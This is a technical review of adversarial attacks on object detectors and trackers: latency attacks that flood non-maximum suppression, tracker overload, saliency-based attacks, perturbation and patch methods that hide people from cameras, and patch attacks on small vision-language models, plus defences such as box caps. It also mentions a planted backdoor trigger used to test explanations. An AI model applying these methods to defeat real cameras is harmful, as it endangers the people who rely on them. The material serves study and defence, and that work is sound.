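*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks NMS through its overlap test. Boxes A and B overlap heavily because both are 200 pixels wide and their centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally. If both shrank to 15 pixels wide around the same centres, they would not touch, and NMS would keep both.

The attack alters the picture so that the detector produces many small boxes with high scores. One version directly lowers the IoU of every pair of boxes, which takes a lot of computation because YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates. The version that needs the least computation only raises the scores and shrinks the boxes. In the tests, 99.9% of the resulting detections were false and mean AP fell to 0.

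The attack also worked from printed posters. For cases where the attacker doesn't know which detector is in use, the team optimised one pattern against several popular models at once. This is a reasonable approach because 1,561 of the 1,696 object detection projects they found on GitHub used one of seven designs. Anyone watching the live picture would notice thousands of boxes, but an automatic count or alert would be useless.

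### Flooding NMS

Later attacks aim to cause delay. NMS may have to make n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates, which is 5,050 for 101 candidates and about 180 million for 19,000.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, designed a single perturbation that works on any frame of a video. It raises the scores of thousands of background candidates just above the confidence threshold, shrinks their boxes and is designed to preserve the real detections. A mild version made YOLOv5 45% slower while the model still found 77% of the original objects. A strong version slowed the processing of a video from about 40 frames a second to 16, but in tests on still images it preserved only 18% of the objects.

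The perturbation only slowed the model it was optimised for. When optimised on YOLOv5, it produced only about 10 candidates for non-maximum suppression (NMS) in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4. But those models missed 90% or more of the original objects, so the failed latency attack still worked as a vanishing attack, which hides objects from the detector.

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that shrinking the boxes adds little delay. When the IoU limit was set so that NMS deleted almost every box, a typical attacked image kept 550 boxes and took 200 milliseconds in total. When the limit was set so that NMS deleted nothing, the image kept 24,381 boxes and took 245 milliseconds. The delay depends far more on how many boxes enter NMS than on how many remain afterward. The Overload attack therefore only raises scores, concentrating on parts of the image that still have few boxes.

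Overload raised the average time per image from 23 to 230 milliseconds on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for cameras and robots, and from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre card. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and has to compute a new perturbation for each image.

Groundswell, the attack from the first section, again uses a single perturbation for all frames. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi found that the middle 30% of a driving picture contains over 71% of the objects. Groundswell can leave that band alone and fill the sky and road with false candidates. The table shows results on a desktop graphics card for its most aggressive setting, which does not spare the band.

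| Model | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 101 → 19,000 | 1.7 → 30.7 ms | 15.2 → 41.4 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv8s | 52 → 6,400 | 1.5 → 5.2 ms | 12.8 → 18.2 ms | 21% |
| YOLO11s | 50 → 7,500 | 1.6 → 6.4 ms | 15.3 → 20.9 ms | 9% |

Only YOLOv5s takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames. It uses three anchors per grid cell and can produce 25,200 candidates from a 640-pixel input. The newer models dropped anchors and produce one candidate per cell, or 8,400 in total. This change cut the maximum number of comparisons to about a ninth and, as a side effect, removed most of this threat.

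Xia and colleagues propose delivering the pattern with a sticker on the lens or a projector, but they tested it only on digital images. The pattern was also sensitive to brightness. Darkening the images by a fifth of the brightness range cut the number of candidates from about 15,500 to 6,100. Training the pattern on varied brightness raised the count for the darkened images to about 9,600.

Flipped bits can slow NMS too, as *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) reports, and so can a backdoor.

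### Do the delays matter in practice?

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis and colleagues built a framework called EVADE and used it to test four attacks, namely Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a refinement of Phantom Sponges. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the tests covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three file formats, three sets of pictures and three defences.

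The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. The universal perturbations also failed on pictures from a different collection, including when both collections contained driving pictures. Each of the three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of final boxes. The later software could tolerate the delays, and Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that the attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

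The evidence on transfer is strong, and it means an attacker has to know exactly which model a camera runs. The evidence on time is weaker because, as the survey points out, the team did not time every attack on every platform. They measured how long NMS took with artificial sets of boxes, then calculated how many candidates it would take to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. No model could produce that many when NMS ran on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach two seconds, while YOLOv8 stayed under 500 milliseconds.

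The first finding is hard to reconcile with the 230 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on a Jetson. Different NMS software may explain the difference, since the original attack papers did not state all the most important settings. EVADE also covered only YOLO models.

The consequences for a fixed security camera depend on how the software handles late frames. At 230 milliseconds per image, it processes 4.3 frames a second. If it skips late frames, a person who takes ten seconds to cross the doorway still appears in 43 processed frames, which is enough for most alert rules. If it queues every frame, one minute of video takes almost seven minutes to process, and an alert may come long after the person has left. Skipping frames is an easy defence, but it makes fast objects harder to track because they move further between processed frames.

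### Overloading the tracker

A tracker that compares every track with every new box needs more computation as the number of tracks or boxes grows. The number of boxes is usually limited, often to 300 per frame, but tracks accumulate. If 300 new false boxes appeared in every frame and each track lasted 30 frames, the tracker would hold 9,000 tracks and make 2.7 million comparisons per frame.

SlowTrack exploits this build-up. It makes false boxes appear in one region of the picture long enough to start tracks, then moves to another region, and returns to each before its tracks expire. The rule that tolerates missed detections keeps the false tracks active between visits. The survey reports that SlowTrack made the tracking step 454 times slower on average and the whole system 28 times slower. In a separate measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, the tracker held 1,678 tracks instead of 21, and its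 time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, about 43 times. Tracking accuracy also collapsed, which makes the attack conspicuous.

Ma and colleagues also ran SlowTrack in a driving simulator, but they report a crash rate of about 95% in the abstract and 70% in the introduction. Earlier attacks caused crashes in about 30% of runs. *SlowPerception* (2024) applied the idea by projecting patterns into real driving scenes instead of altering the digital image. On average, the tracker held 1,918 tracks and the delay was 2.5 seconds.

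Removing NMS protects the detector but not the tracker. *Can't Slow me Down* (2025) timed DETR and RT-DETR on pictures made by repeating one object in a grid. The number of objects barely affected the processing time, because these models always evaluate the same number of slots.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked three such detectors paired with a tracker, again on a Jetson AGX Orin. The perturbation raises the scores of many widely spaced boxes, so each false box tends to start its own track. Detector time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows how many times longer the detector and tracker together took under attack. The small perturbation changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the large one by at most 32.

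| Detector | ByteTrack, small | ByteTrack, large | OC-SORT, small | OC-SORT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10n | 1.47 | 6.90 | 2.11 | 13.54 |
| YOLO26n | 1.18 | 3.10 | 1.37 | 5.09 |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

No frame took longer than 33 milliseconds with either tracker under the small perturbation. Under the large one, every frame exceeded that limit for YOLOv10n with OC-SORT, but none did for YOLO26n with ByteTrack. The choice of tracker matters about as much as the choice of detector. RT-DETR-l looks robust partly because it is already slow, so extra tracking time increases its total processing time by a smaller percentage. On one set of crowded scenes, the small perturbation still more than doubled its tracking time.

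TrackFlood requires full knowledge of the detector and control of the digital image. An attacker with that much access could usually do more harm by hiding people.

### Limiting work and limiting results

Ultralytics' software limits the number of boxes both before and after NMS, but neither limit normally protects NMS from having to process too many candidates. The first, `max_nms`, passes on at most the 30,000 highest-scoring candidates, but even YOLOv5 produces only 25,200 from a 640-pixel input. The second, `max_det`, keeps at most 300 boxes, but it applies only after NMS has finished.

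One of the defences in the EVADE tests lowered `max_det` from 300 to 10. Under attack, the number of final boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 in normal pictures. The change did not make NMS faster, because NMS had already made all its comparisons, but it did reduce the tracker's work, since the tracker receives the final boxes.

Lowering `max_nms` to 1,000 would limit NMS to about 500,000 comparisons instead of 180 million. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a cap may discard real objects, and that stopping NMS after a fixed time would give the attacker the interruption they want. A cap should do little harm against their own attack, because the attack raises false candidates' scores only just past the threshold, and a dog scoring 0.90 stays near the top of the list. An attacker who expected the cap could try to push the false scores higher, but that is harder to do for thousands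 of candidates in one picture.

The TrackFlood team tested a cap between the detector and the tracker:

| Detector | Most boxes admitted | Slowdown, small perturbation | Normal detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | no cap | 8% | 100% |
| RT-DETR-l | 40 | 7% | 97% |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 1% | 42% |
| YOLO26n | no cap | 17% | 100% |
| YOLO26n | 10 | 10% | 95% |
| YOLO26n | 5 | 3% | 67% |

Avoiding an 8% delay doesn't justify losing more than half of all detections. A cap well above the normal number of objects removes few detections and still limits the extreme cases. Even then, a cap of 40 per frame allows up to 1,200 tracks to build up over 30 frames, so the tracker also needs a way to delete suspicious tracks early. Shortening the 30-frame period would help, but the camera would then lose people more easily when something briefly blocks the view.

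Other defences act before NMS. *Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) resized incoming pictures to disrupt the perturbation, which cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5 model by 90%. *Can't Slow me Down* trained the detector on attacked pictures and raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX. Both take more effort than counting candidates. If a camera watching a quiet doorway normally sends 50 candidates to NMS and suddenly sends 6,000, the jump is easy to flag, whatever caused it.

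## Finding out what a detection depends on

A camera's log can show that a box vanished or a label changed, but not which part of the picture caused the change. A saliency map estimates which pixels most affected a given output. Developers use these maps to find flaws in a detector, and an attacker could use them to choose where to interfere.

### Why a classifier's map is not enough

A classifier labels the whole picture, so a single map can show which pixels led to the label "dog". A detector labels each object separately, so if there are two dogs on the doorstep, each dog needs its own map. The pixels that determine a dog's label may also differ from those that determine where its box ends.

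Grad-CAM, a popular tool for classifiers, weights each grid of features by its average effect on a class score, which discards information about where in the grid that effect occurs. In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) applied Grad-CAM to a detector and found that the map for one person highlighted everyone in the picture. On COCO, only 21% of the maps' total strength fell inside the boxes they were supposed to explain.

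### Hiding parts of the picture at random

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

1. Make 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a 16-by-16 grid with about half its cells hidden, which the software enlarges to the size of the picture and shifts by a random amount.
2. Run the detector on the picture under each mask.
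3. Compare every proposed box with the original detection by multiplying three numbers: their IoU, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and the new box's objectness, if the detector has such a value. The highest product becomes the mask's weight.
4. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up the results.

A pixel gets a high value if the detection tends to survive when that pixel is visible. Suppose the dog's head is on the left and its tail on the right, and there are just three masks, each hiding one part. The original detection is box A, (100, 200, 300, 400).

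| Hidden part | Best new box | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (120, 200, 300, 400) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Body | (100, 200, 278, 400) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Tail | (100, 200, 230, 400) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The head is visible under the second and third masks, so its average weight is (0.62 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.57. The tail gets 0.42 and the body 0.37. The head matters most, but each weight combines label and position, so the map doesn't show that the head supports the label while the tail supports the position.

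D-RISE took about 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. It can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed, if someone supplies the correct box. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector picked up useful features but lost the object at a later step.

No single grid cell size suits both a distant face and a nearby car. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grid with irregular segments at five scales, which gave less noisy maps with 4,000 masks.

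### A separate map for each side of the box

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. ODAM calculates the gradient of one chosen output at every position in a feature grid, smooths it, multiplies it by the feature values and keeps the positive results. The output can be the class score or the position of any side of the box.

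Take the same dog and a single feature grid, with a value of 2 at the head, 1 at the body and 1 at the tail. Suppose the head of the network calculates:

- dog logit = 1.0 × head + 0.2 × body = 2.2
- distance to the right side = 22 × body + 70 × tail = 92 pixels

The distance starts from the centre of a grid cell at 208, so the right side is at 300. The gradients are simply the multipliers, and multiplying them by the feature values gives two different maps:

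| Part | Map for "dog" | Map for the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 0 |
| Body | 0.2 | 22 |
| Tail | 0 | 70 |

Hiding the tail moves the box's right side to 230 but leaves the dog's score at 0.90. Hiding the head lowers the logit to 0.2 and the score to 0.55 without moving the right side. Real detectors are more complex, and their gradients are accurate only for small changes, so the products are estimates.

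On real pictures, Zhao and Chan found that class maps concentrate on the central part of an object, while maps for the sides follow its extent. In one picture, a dog's head mattered to all the detectors they compared, although the maps otherwise looked different. ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds to produce a map, while D-RISE takes roughly three minutes on the same detector.

*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) produces five maps per detection, one for the class and one for each side of the box. It reduces noise by averaging the maps from 20 slightly altered copies of the picture. To test the side maps, Gwon and Howell divided each object into thirds and checked whether, for example, the map for the left side fell on the left third. The overlap was substantial, but it was low for some objects.

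Attention weights in DETR-type detectors can also be used to make maps. They control how much information each query takes from each position in the picture. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) combines these weights across several layers into one map per object, without masking or gradients. Combining layers is sensible because, as the paper notes, earlier research found that raw attention weights often don't show what a decision was based on. A query can take information from a position without that information changing the result.

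### Context, parts and a planted dot

Detectors often depend on things outside an object's bounding box. Petsiuk and colleagues found that ski poles helped a detector find skis, and that a tap helped it find the sink below. Inside the box, a cat's face mattered more than its body, and a person's upper half mattered more than the legs. For giraffes, the whole body mattered.

The same dependence can explain errors. In one picture, the detector called a television a microwave because of its surroundings. Truong and colleagues traced the label "couch" on a bed to the bed's context, and a false "bench" detection mostly to the ground. In another case, the map for a badly fitted box around a table covered the tabletop but not the legs.

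D-RISE explains detections after the fact, so Petsiuk and colleagues tested it on a detector with a flaw they had planted. They trained YOLOv3 on pictures with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box, then moved the dot. A dot on an empty background could produce a false hydrant detection, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot as the cause. A dot inside the real box made the predicted box narrower. This is good evidence that D-RISE can find a strong, compact cause, but most real causes are weaker or more spread out.

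Changing the background is a stronger test of whether a detection depends on context than any map. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted objects from single-object COCO pictures into photographs of other places. The table compares the results with those on the original pictures.

| Detector | AP kept | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26m | 93% | +159% | −48% |
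| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% |
| D-FINE-L | 87% | +152% | −33% |
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% |
| RF-DETR-L | 78% | +184% | −53% |

The increases are relative to each detector's original misses, so a detector that missed few objects at first can show a large percentage increase. False alarms fell partly because the team chose backgrounds with no detectable objects. Pasting could itself cause errors, but the team reports the same pattern in unaltered pictures of objects in unsuitable scenes.

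The detectors seemed to form fewer valid candidates. Most of the missed objects had not been detected even with a low score, so lowering the confidence threshold would probably recover few of them. For a security camera, this is a reason to test the detector at the actual doorway instead of relying on its AP on COCO.

### Concepts inside a detector

A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence for a detection is, but not which features the detector recognized there. If the map highlights a window, the detector may have responded to glass, a bright rectangle or part of a car. The studies of curve and dog-head units described earlier address this question for classifiers, but comparable work on detectors is scarce.

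*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) analyses a YOLOv6 model that finds cars in drone pictures of floods. The method divides a detection's score among the units in the previous layer, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this for each earlier layer. In the dog example, it would divide the logit of 2.2 into 2.0 for the head and 0.2 for the body.

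The team then grouped the training detections by which features they relied on and found four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The method gives a warning when a new detection fits none of these groups well. In one case, the model labelled a roof window as a white car. The detection relied much more than usual on a feature for the side windows of white vehicles, so the method flagged it as an outlier.

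That is a promising way to catch false alarms, but the paper shows only one such case and doesn't report how often the method flags real cars. The detector was also weak, with an AP of 0.425 for cars at a pass mark of 0.5.

The team also removed features in order of importance, and ranking them by how active they were worked only slightly better than a random order. A strongly active feature may therefore contribute little to the detection. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that in image backbones, looking at the pictures that activate a feature most can mislead when the feature isn't tied to one place.

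Another approach fixes the concepts in advance. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses 73 named concepts to explain the classes of objects found in aerial pictures. Some concepts describe the object's shape and colour, and others the background in a larger crop. This clearly separates the object from its context, but it can't reveal a cause that is missing from the list, such as a blue dot.

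### Testing a map

The deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records how fast the detection's score falls. Suppose the dog's score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0 as the test removes each quarter of the pixels. The area under that curve is 0.21. If removing pixels in a random order gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, the area is 0.54, so the map is much better than chance. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty picture in the same order, and a higher area is better.

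Zhao and Chan ran both tests on FCOS, a one-stage detector, and also measured where each map's strength lay:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Strongest point inside the box | 27% | 83% | 92% |
| Share of map inside the box | 21% | 17% | 73% |

D-RISE and ODAM score almost equally on deletion, but D-RISE puts 17% of its map's strength inside the box, while ODAM puts 73% there. Part of the difference is faint noise that D-RISE spreads across the background. A map that stays inside the box isn't necessarily more accurate, though, since detectors also use the surrounding context. When Zhao and Chan retrained the detector to produce tidier maps, the share inside the box rose to 80%, but the deletion and insertion scores got slightly worse. In a separate survey, people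 ranked ODAM's maps first 54% of the time, but this measures only how convincing the maps look.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes masking methods as closer to the truth than pure gradients because they measure how the model responds when evidence is removed. But a half-hidden picture looks unlike anything in the training set, so the detector may respond to the mask itself. Deletion has the same problem. Its scores depend on how much of the picture each step removes, what replaces it and which class's confidence the tester measures, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026).

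A more basic test of a saliency map replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates the idea with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so new weights must change it.

D-RISE passed the sanity check because its maps became unintelligible when the detector's weights were randomized. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four gradient methods on three detectors and scored the changes by eye. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 1 with two methods and 5 with the other two. With random weights, SSD's maps still showed edges, which could easily be mistaken for an explanation.

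The team concluded that the detector matters more than the method, although the Faster R-CNN scores show that the method matters too. They examined only 15 images, so a developer should repeat the test on the detector in use.

### Changing the map but not the answer

Someone can also alter a picture to produce a misleading map. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes the attack as a search for a small change to the picture that makes the map as different as possible without changing the predicted class. *DANCE* (2020) tested three versions, which lower the map's values for the most important pixels, raise them for a chosen region, or shift the map's centre.

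Both papers deal with classifiers, but the same calculation should work against gradient maps for detectors, because a small change to the picture can alter those gradients too. D-RISE is probably harder to mislead, since the attacker would have to influence the results under thousands of random masks. In either case, a map made from a suspect picture after an incident is weak evidence of what caused the error.

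### Small pixel sets as targets

If an explanation identifies the pixels a detection depends on, changing them should be an efficient attack. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, tested this on YOLO11n, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-l, using COCO pictures in which the detector had found exactly one object. For each detection, they looked for a minimal set of pixels that was enough to produce it with the rest of the picture masked.

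The sets extended outside the box in 62% of cases for YOLO11n, 63% for RT-DETR and about 75% for Faster R-CNN. (The last figure is rough because the categories behind it add up to more than 100%.) Most of these sets were only partly outside. In YOLO11n's most confident detections, an average of 94% of the set lay inside the box, compared with 53% in the least confident. Context therefore seems to matter most for the least confident detections, which are already the easiest to hide.

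The team's attack, BlackCAtt, adds noise to pixels from the set. Its basic version uses only the detector's labels and boxes. When the visible change was kept below a fixed limit, the best version removed YOLO11n's detection in 33% of pictures, changed its label in 22% and added a false detection in 53%. For noise around the edge of the box, the corresponding figures were 10%, 4% and 23%.

The team also took two existing attacks that use the detector's scores and restricted them to the same pixel sets. Square Attack normally makes faint changes across the whole picture, while Sparse-RS makes strong changes to very few pixels. These are the results on YOLO11n:

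| Attack | Pixels changed | Removed | Relabelled | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99% | 27.7% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| Square Attack, restricted | 5–7% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 70.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% | 76.9% | 5.6% | 88.2% |
| Sparse-RS, restricted | 0.5% | 64.1% | 3.2% | 73.7% |

RT-DETR's detections were harder to remove. Square Attack removed 8.1% of them, or 4.7% when restricted, but still added false detections in about nine out of ten pictures.

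When Square Attack could change only the explained pixels, it kept 87% of its success at removing YOLO11n's detections while changing about a fourteenth as many pixels. The explained sets therefore contain many of the weak points, but not all of them, because Sparse-RS did better when it could choose its few pixels freely. A comparison with random sets of the same size near the object would have shown more clearly how much the explanation contributed.

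The gap exists partly because a set can be sufficient without being necessary. If the dog's head alone is enough for "dog", and its body and tail together are also enough, damaging the head leaves the second set intact. Navaratnarajah and colleagues attacked only one set per object and suggest that other sufficient sets may explain many of the failures. Likewise, a developer who trains a detector to resist changes to one highlighted region could miss other regions that are also sufficient.

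These attacks are also far from a practical threat to a camera. They alter the digital image, and finding each set of pixels takes about 2,125 runs of the detector, as many as it would need to process over a minute of video at 30 frames a second. In a smaller test on pictures with several objects, Sparse-RS removed detections in 13% of cases, down from 77%, and the best version of BlackCAtt removed them in 16%.

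## Altered pixels and printed patterns

An attacker who controls the digital picture can change every pixel slightly, while one with a printer can change part of the scene drastically but can't control the angle, the light or the camera. Both usually use the same calculation to design their patterns.

### How tiny changes add up

The doorway frame consists of 1,228,800 numbers. The gradients used to make some saliency maps can also show how slightly increasing each number would affect the dog's logit. An attacker can use these gradients to erase the detection by lowering every number that supports "dog" and raising every number that counts against it.

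Suppose the numbers range from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them from 0 to 1 would move the dog's logit by 0.0001. A change of 0.031, about 8 of 255 brightness levels, moves the logit by 0.0000031. But if all 1,228,800 numbers change by this amount, each in the direction that lowers the logit, the logit falls by 3.8, from 2.2 to −1.6. The score drops from 0.90 to 0.17, and a camera with a threshold of 0.25 no longer reports the dog.

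Random noise of the same strength would change the logit by about 0.003, because the increases and decreases from individual pixels nearly cancel. A detector can therefore work under ordinary camera noise and still fail on an equally faint, deliberate perturbation.

Attackers limit the change to keep it hard to see. The limit can apply to each number separately, as above, or to the picture as a whole. Lébé and colleagues applied it to the whole picture, allowing the squares of all the changes to add up to at most 9. Spread evenly over a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, that is about 1.5 brightness levels per number. A standard SSD detector's mean AP still fell from 78.7% to about 2%, whether the attack aimed to hide objects, invent them or relabel them.

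### One procedure, three results

Training fixes the pictures and adjusts the weights. TOG, the family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, fixes the weights and adjusts the picture:

new picture = current picture − 0.008 × sign of the loss gradient

The software then trims any number that has moved more than 0.031 from its original value, and repeats the step up to ten times. The repetition matters because the gradient changes as the picture changes. The choice of loss determines the result:

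- For vanishing, the attack lowers the ordinary training loss as if the correct answer were an empty list.
- For fabrication, it takes the detector's normal output as the answer and raises the loss. Nearly all candidate boxes are normally empty, so the loss rises sharply when they report objects.
- For mislabelling, it keeps the boxes, swaps the class names and lowers the loss. The new name can be the second most likely class or the least likely one.

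In the mislabelling tests, YOLOv3's AP fell to 4.6% when the target was the second most likely class and to 1.7% when it was the least likely. These figures measure the loss of correct detections, not how often the target label replaced them.

Calculating a perturbation for each picture took 370 milliseconds on a smaller YOLOv3 model, longer than the 33 milliseconds between video frames. A universal perturbation, which works on any picture, took eight hours to prepare but only 1.4 milliseconds to apply. It was weaker than the per-picture perturbations, leaving the larger YOLOv3 with an AP of 14% and one version of SSD with 46%.

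### Attacks without the model's internals

Computing a detector's gradients requires white-box access, which outsiders rarely have. One alternative is to optimise the pattern on another model, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers to the target. It often does, because detectors trained on similar pictures learn similar features.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage clothing this way and tested it on computer-generated images of a person. A pattern optimised on YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLOv5 in 76% of pictures, from YOLO26 in 63% and from FCOS, a detector with a different design, in 97%. It worked much better on other models than the latency attacks, which usually failed on any model they weren't optimised on. A hiding attack only has to lower some scores, rather than raise thousands of them as a latency attack does.

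Chow and colleagues trained each universal perturbation on the detector it was meant to fool, although they call the attack black-box. An attacker needs full access to the detector to train the perturbation but none to apply it.

Alternatively, the attacker can use a query-based attack, which means changing part of the picture, submitting it to the model and keeping the change if the score falls. If a dog scores 0.90, the attacker keeps an altered patch of fur that lowers the score to 0.88 and discards one that raises it to 0.91. This takes thousands of attempts and works best when the model returns its scores. A passer-by gets no output from someone else's security camera, so in practice the attacker would query a copy of the same model at home.

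### What a printed pattern has to survive

RAND, a US research institute, notes that altering every pixel is impractical in the physical world because an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise into a remote sensor. A patch leaves most of the picture unchanged but makes much larger changes to a small area.

A camera can see a printed patch tilted, wrinkled, badly lit or only a few pixels wide. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise as the main difficulties, and describes testing of such attacks as limited. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) examined how a YOLO patch's size, position, rotation, brightness and hue affected its performance. Differences in image processing between cameras can also strongly affect whether a patch keeps working, according to earlier work cited in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial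 Vehicle Detection* (2026).

The usual remedy is to optimise the patch's average result over many random variations rather than its best result in a single one. Suppose the dog's logit must fall by 3.3 to hide it. Pattern A lowers it by 5 when seen straight on and by 0 when tilted. Pattern B lowers it by 3.5 in both cases. The average is 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B, so the optimisation selects B, which hides the dog in both views, even though A has a larger effect straight on. Designers also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur.

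None of this restores detail lost to distance, which left the A4 sheet in the earlier example about seven pixels wide at 10 metres.

### The first patch to hide a person

In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium published a colourful printed square that lowered a detector's confidence that a person was present. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) described it as something people could print and hang around their necks. Many later hiding patches build on this idea.

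The 2019 patch works poorly against YOLOv5, a newer detector. In tests by Wang, Long and colleagues, it hid a computer-generated person in 12.6% of pictures, about the same as clothes with unoptimised random camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the patch's pattern over all the clothing raised its success rate to 62.1%, so much of the weakness came from the small area the patch covered.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a far better result for the same method, which cut YOLOv5's AP to 13%. They pasted patches onto flat photographs of people, while the AdvTiles team rendered a clothed figure from many sides and distances. How effective an attack appears can depend heavily on how it is tested.

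### Eleven models and a grey patch

An adversarial patch worn on the chest also covers part of the body, and that alone may account for some of its success. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, controlled for this with a plain grey patch of the same size. They took only the pictures in which the model still found the person with the grey patch, and measured how many of those people it missed with the adversarial patch.

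Suppose the grey patch hides the person in 40 of 100 pictures, and the adversarial patch hides the person in the same 40 and 15 more. The adversarial patch's raw success rate is 55%, but the pattern itself accounts for success in 15 of the 60 pictures where the grey patch failed, or 25%.

The study compared six detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on a device. Three of the detectors have a fixed list of classes, and the other three, YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO, accept a text description. The team optimised a separate patch for each model, with full access to the model, on 1,324 pictures containing one person each. Each side of the patch was half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person. The patches for detectors were fine, busy patterns, while those for the vision-language models contained shapes resembling text.

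The team tested the patches on 331 other pictures and sorted the failures into three kinds: no box, a box on the patch, and a box somewhere else. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the person was at least 0.5. The last column gives the overall result on 999 street pictures from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The team did not use these pictures to train the patches. All figures in the table are percentages.

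| Model | All failures | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere | All failures, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
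| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't necessarily make a camera safer. Output format explains much of the difference between these models. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin a box with a special marker, so a patch that makes the marker unlikely removes the whole box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always write some, so the patch can only push the box off target.

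The low figures for those three may partly reflect an attack that suits them badly, because the team tried only to suppress boxes, not to move them. The wording of the request also matters. The same patch's success rate on MiniCPM-V rose from 9.2% to 42.7% of pictures when the team asked the model to "identify" the person instead of using the request the patch was trained on. On LFM2.5-VL, other wordings lowered the rate from 14.3% to about 2% or less.

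Some models failed differently on the Waymo pictures. For InternVL3, missing boxes fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. This model finds few of the people in street scenes even without a patch, so its Waymo figures are based on only 305 pictures.

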